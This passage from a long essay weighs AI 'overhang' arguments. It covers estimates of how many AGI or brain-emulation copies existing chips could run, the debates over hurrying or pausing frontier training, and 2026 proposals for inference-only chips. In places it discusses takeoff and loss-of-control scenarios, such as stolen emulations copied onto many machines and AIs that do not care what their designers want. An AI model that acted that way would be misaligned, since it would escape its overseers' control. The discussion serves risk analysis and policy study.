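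Commenters on Cannell's first post objected that a machine doesn't have to be more efficient than a brain, because its owner can make it as large as a factory. Other writers disputed his claim that the brain's hardware is near the physical limit. Neither dispute matters much to the hardware overhang, because at his figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for each copy, existing chips could run 1.6 million human-level systems. If correct, his argument rules out a program that suddenly becomes thousands of times more efficient than a brain, but not one that matches the brain's efficiency and arrives when the chips are already there.

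### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for the brain's algorithm. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail, and software would reproduce how its cells affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), based on a workshop in Oxford. Researchers would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but Sandberg and Bostrom stress that nobody would need to know why the brain works as a whole.

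The compute required depends on how much detail matters. AI Impacts (2015) lists the roadmap's estimates for the three levels that workshop participants thought most plausible. The last two columns of the table give these estimates in chips.

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s for one emulation | H100s for one emulation | Emulations on 16 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 16,000 |
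| Electrical behaviour within each cell | 10²² | 10 million | 1 |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | None at human speed |

An actual simulation falls between the first two rows. In 2006, researchers modelled 22 million neurons on an IBM supercomputer rated at 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and each second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons and human speed, this comes to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the same 16 million chips could run about 50 such brains. (The roadmap warns that communication between processors is a major bottleneck, so the true number could be lower.)

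The world already has enough chips for brain emulation at the coarsest level, but the necessary scans and neuroscience are still missing. Emulation at the middle level still needs more chips, because the current stock could run only one or two emulations. If that stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take seven years to reach 1,000.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) modeled what would happen if computing, scanning and neuroscience became ready in different orders. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, each with random values for the level of detail required, the project's budget, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrives once scanning and neuroscience are ready and the project can afford enough computing. Sandberg then counted how many emulations a million dollars would buy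 on that date, because he thought emulations would begin to compete with human workers at about a million dollars each.

| Last obstacle to fall | Share of futures | Emulations per million dollars at arrival | Likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 0.001 to 1 | Emulated animals give years of warning |
| Neuroscience | 35% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions | Success may follow decades of apparent failure |
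| Scanning | 8% | Often up to 1,000, sometimes billions | Many copies of a few scanned people |

This is Shulman and Sandberg's argument again, with a scan or a biological discovery in place of the missing algorithm. The percentages are not robust. With a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience was the last obstacle in 51% of futures and computing power in 32%. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, and he is unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results. The difference between the rows is more reliable, because it follows from the order of events.

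Sandberg and Bostrom expect extra funding to speed up scanning and computing fairly easily, but to help neuroscience much less. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly divides the task into scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model. If successful emulations of small animals attract investors, they could pay for the remaining scans and rent existing chips. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore the most likely cause of a long delay followed by a large overhang.

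A stolen emulation would be especially dangerous in that situation, because whoever copied the file could start it on many machines at once. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that open research would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

Progress towards emulation could also produce Byrnes's kind of AI first. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg noted that emulation might lead to AI by yielding insights into thinking. Researchers who learned enough about the cortex to emulate it might notice the learning algorithm and write it directly for silicon. If that program needed only Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same chips could run 10,000 times as many copies of it as of even the coarsest emulation.

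### Rules and facts written by hand

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions by logic. Its main limits have been a shortage of ideas and the labor of writing the knowledge down. Suppose a system needs 100 million facts and an expert can enter ten an hour. Entering them all would take 5,000 people a year, working 2,000 hours each, and more chips wouldn't speed that up. Language models might, because they can draft such statements quickly, although someone would still have to find the errors.

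If logic-based AI succeeded late, it might not have much suitable hardware to run on. AI chips are built to do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, while a logic program spends much of its time choosing between branches, which ordinary processors handle better. The world has many ordinary processors, but counts of H100-equivalents are little help in estimating how many copies of such a program those processors could run. A hybrid that used a neural network for most of its work would be closer to the cases above.

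### Researchers who expect a new method

Like Byrnes, some other researchers expect AGI to come from something other than a larger language model. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, said that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

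Alexander estimates how long a new method might take with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years has an even chance of lasting another a. In its usual form:

chance of no successor after t more years = a / (a + t)

The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a one in four chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a one in four chance that it comes within about five. The method is crude because he chose the landmarks with hindsight and the next one may not lead to AGI. Byrnes's own guess for brain-like AGI, 5 to 25 years from 2025, is similar.

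Alexander also points out that it took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale up, which they have now done. A laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. Yet he expects progress to continue from wherever language models stall, at about the same rate, because laboratories would try the ideas they already had and keep whichever worked. That is plausible for a method that resembles current ones. But if a method needed much less compute, large clusters would let a laboratory do years of scaling in months, and Alexander gives no reason why the old rate should hold.

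Because of the big computers Sutskever describes, the discovery is more likely to happen in a well-funded laboratory than in a basement. The laboratory could test the idea on a few dozen chips and, as soon as it worked, move it to hundreds of thousands without renting them. But Alexander thinks the leading laboratories won't risk switching to something else as long as language models keep improving. The search for an alternative would then stay small while the stock of chips kept growing, and those conditions produce the largest overhang when an idea comes late.

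## Does the argument favour hurrying, pausing or limiting chips?

The overhang can be reduced by finding the algorithm sooner or by making fewer chips. Either can have the same effect in the earlier formula, copies at arrival = 2^(D/d), where D is the delay and d is the time compute takes to double. If compute grows 60% a year, a ten-year delay leaves room for 110 copies. Halving D or doubling d cuts that to about 10. But halving D also brings AGI forward by five years, and the formula leaves out how well prepared people would be, so those who accept it can still give opposite advice.

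In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that if a late, sharp transition looked likely, researchers should either try to remove the obstacles in software now or bring forward brain emulation. He presumed that removing the obstacles would be very hard, because someone would already have done it if it were easy. He thought emulation was more promising, because work on scanning and neuroscience could speed it up and emulations would be easier to keep docile than other AI. But work on emulation could stall too. In that case, he suggested building institutions that could cope with a late surprise, perhaps by restraining arms races or slowing Moore's law. He saw little incentive for anyone to maintain such protections for years against something that seemed unlikely.

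### Altman's case for hurrying

In February 2023, Sam Altman used the overhang as a reason to build AGI soon. In a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and to make more likely "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would leave more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

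One reader found Altman's argument confusing because developers could still enlarge their training runs a great deal, so an AGI built soon would arrive when the overhang was large. Another answered that Altman probably meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both readers have a point, because the first is describing the training overhang and the second is describing the hardware overhang. Since 2023 the training overhang has shrunk and the stock of chips has grown, so an AGI built in 2023 would have had much more room for a sudden increase in training than one built now, but far fewer chips to run copies on.

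Hurrying reduces the hardware overhang only if delay creates it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that the cluster used to train an AI can run many copies of it once training ends. That would be true whether training ended in 2023 or 2033, so hurrying would not prevent this kind of overhang.

They also expect intelligence to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but it was too fast for other animals to adapt meaningfully, and they think AI could advance too fast for people in the same way. The comparison shows that small gains in ability can add up to a large gain in power. It is weaker evidence about speed, because human evolution was never delayed by the need to build chip factories. Their more basic objection is that nobody knows how to make AIs reliably care about what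 their designers want, and building more of them sooner doesn't solve that problem.

A year after Altman's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, predicted that Altman wouldn't get it, but calculated that 1% of the sum would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that nobody can cite the overhang as a reason for haste while seeking vastly more investment in hardware. Lovely later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

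Altman's conduct doesn't make the argument false. One of Lovely's readers suggested that Altman might want the chips to keep OpenAI in the lead, and so in control at the decisive moment. Hurrying itself leads to more chips, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Useful language models attract customers and investors, who pay for new data centres. The success of ChatGPT is surely a major reason the stock of AI chips has grown so fast. If AGI turns out to need a different idea, the rush to improve language models will have made its arrival more sudden.

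Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase training compute. Such a limit is the policy most likely to create a training overhang.

### What a pause would store up

When developers pause the training of better models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods, the unused improvements accumulate. After the pause, developers could apply them all at once, and people might face several years' progress within months.

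A commenter on RobertM's *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), a LessWrong post, estimated the effect of a three-year pause:

64 (better chips) × 64 (better methods) × 8 (higher spending) ≈ 32,000

The first factor assumes three new generations of gaming card, each four times as good as the last. Chips don't improve nearly that fast. If the price of computing falls 1.4-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the product after three years is about 590, with the same eightfold rise in spending. Developers who never paused would have had the same improvements, so even a full catch-up would make progress more sudden without taking it further than it would have gone anyway.

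The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. The table assumes that the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year and methods would improve threefold a year. The last column shows how much larger a sudden increase in effective training compute could be after three years.

| What stops for three years | What accumulates | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a fixed size | Chips | 16-fold |
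| All training of new frontier models | Chips and methods | 420-fold |
| Frontier training and research on methods | Chips | 16-fold |
| Frontier training and production of AI chips | Methods | 27-fold |
| All three | Nothing | None |

Under a cap on size alone, developers can still use better methods in models below the cap, so most of the improvement reaches the public gradually, though methods that help only very large models could not be used until the cap was lifted. The remaining 16-fold jump equals about twenty months of growth in training compute at the recent rate. AI Impacts adds that policies which make compute more expensive, or slow the spread of ideas, create no overhang, because developers still train the largest models they can afford.

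A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, or developers to evade it. AI Impacts therefore suggests planning ahead for the end of a ceiling, for example by raising it gradually. If the ceiling rose tenfold a year while the chip stock grew 2.5-fold, a 16-fold gap would close in about two years.

None of this does much to reduce the risk from finding the AGI algorithm late. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is 5,000 times larger than the training run Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need, so researchers could keep looking for one while the supply of chips grew. One commenter on RobertM's post worried that a cap might push research towards kinds of AI that are harder to control than language models. RobertM doubted that a government would accidentally steer the big laboratories into better research.

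### Would progress catch up?

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause ends. In one, developers quickly return to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a three-year pause delays all later progress by three years. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had learned from a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, and a company whose models stop improving has less revenue and weaker AI tools for its own research.

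RobertM argues that a pause would slow nearly everything progress depends on, including chip design, chip production, research and recruitment. Several commenters disagreed about chips, because people would still buy them for games and to run existing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% when AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, which gives RobertM's view some support. But an analyst at SemiAnalysis told the paper that a pause wouldn't slow growth by much, because companies could keep serving customers with current models. If he is right, the chip column of the table is more realistic than RobertM thinks.

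RobertM's better argument is that a pause could give safety researchers more time than the overhang takes away. Suppose that without a pause, two years would pass between the first models that greatly help safety research and superintelligence. Developers pause for five years just before that stage, then use the overhang to get through it in one. Researchers have gained five years with today's models and lost one year with much better ones. The pause does harm only if the lost year was worth more than the five gained, which is possible if researchers can learn little from today's models. If developers still take two years to get through the stage, nothing is lost, and RobertM thinks they are unlikely to be faster.

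There are few historical examples of a technology catching up to its old trend after a pause. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then returned rapidly to the old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 because of the war. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, and in 1963 someone broke the record with a jet-powered car. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite reached the earlier trend and soon stalled again. In comments on the LessWrong version, Heninger discussed the American navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, though he thought international politics determined the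 size of navies more than technology did.

Heninger suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. Investors and researchers may also leave a field during a ban. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would fully recover afterwards, but few of his graphs really test this, because outside events seldom stop a technology while its inputs keep improving. None of the inputs he discusses has grown like the stock of AI chips.

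He set aside optical cables because the pause in their progress had technical causes, but that makes them the more relevant case for Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Most new generations of cable needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once. It came late, and performance then rose rapidly back to the old trend. So a delay caused by a hard technical problem can end in a burst of progress, at least in a technology that can't copy itself.

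### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company tightened its security and ran more safety tests, then released its model Astra. Anthropic also paused some training. In September its chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, with independent monitors inside the companies.

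These press accounts don't measure whether OpenAI later made up the lost time. Any catch-up would have been hard to detect, because scores on Epoch AI's capability index have recently risen by about 13 points a year, or half a point in two weeks. The company also kept its chips and staff and continued much of its other research, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about a pause of several years.

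Some people who favoured a slowdown did raise the overhang objection that summer. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, warned that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute as "dry tinder" and cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down. The group's larger plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". They thought this less important for a pause by the United States alone, which could last only about a year before China caught up. At the rates in the table, a one-year pause would store up a 7.5-fold increase.

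The group's simplest proposal would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could switch their chips back to training on the day the rule ended. The group acknowledges that, in the meantime, engineers would keep making models cheaper to run and companies might stockpile training data.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz does not include the overhang among his three basic objections to a pause, which are that coordination is too hard, that the benefits of AI are too great to delay, and that AI isn't powerful enough to need a pause. He also quotes Samuel Hammond, who noted that recent advances had mostly come from older clusters and that vastly more compute was about to come online. That is a training overhang, and Hammond saw it as a reason to prepare a slowdown before the new data centres opened.

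A slowdown might also set a leading developer back less than it fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that gives up half its compute falls only about five months behind.

### Limiting the chips themselves

Sandberg asked who would want to slow Moore's law. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed something close to that, a "hardwired pause" on frontier training that could last ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making inference-only chips. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that inference-only chips could run existing models efficiently, and that designers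 could restrict the chips to approved models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group explain that governments would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them in a renewed race.

This plan would reduce the training overhang directly. Its effect on the hardware overhang depends on how the chips are restricted to approved models. Chips with one model built into their circuits couldn't run a newly discovered AGI, but inference chips that accept any model would increase the number of copies that could run. The plan would also have to phase out the old chips thoroughly. If 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 stayed in use, they would have enough computing power for 1.6 million copies at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each.

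The researchers concede that governments may be unable to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. Their plan relies on a model well beyond Astra needing hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after ten years a model as capable as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, would need only 8.5 × 10²¹. Ten H100s could do that in ten days at full speed. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, the rate Byrnes attributes to changes in the core algorithm, the same model would still need more than 1,000 H100s running for a year.
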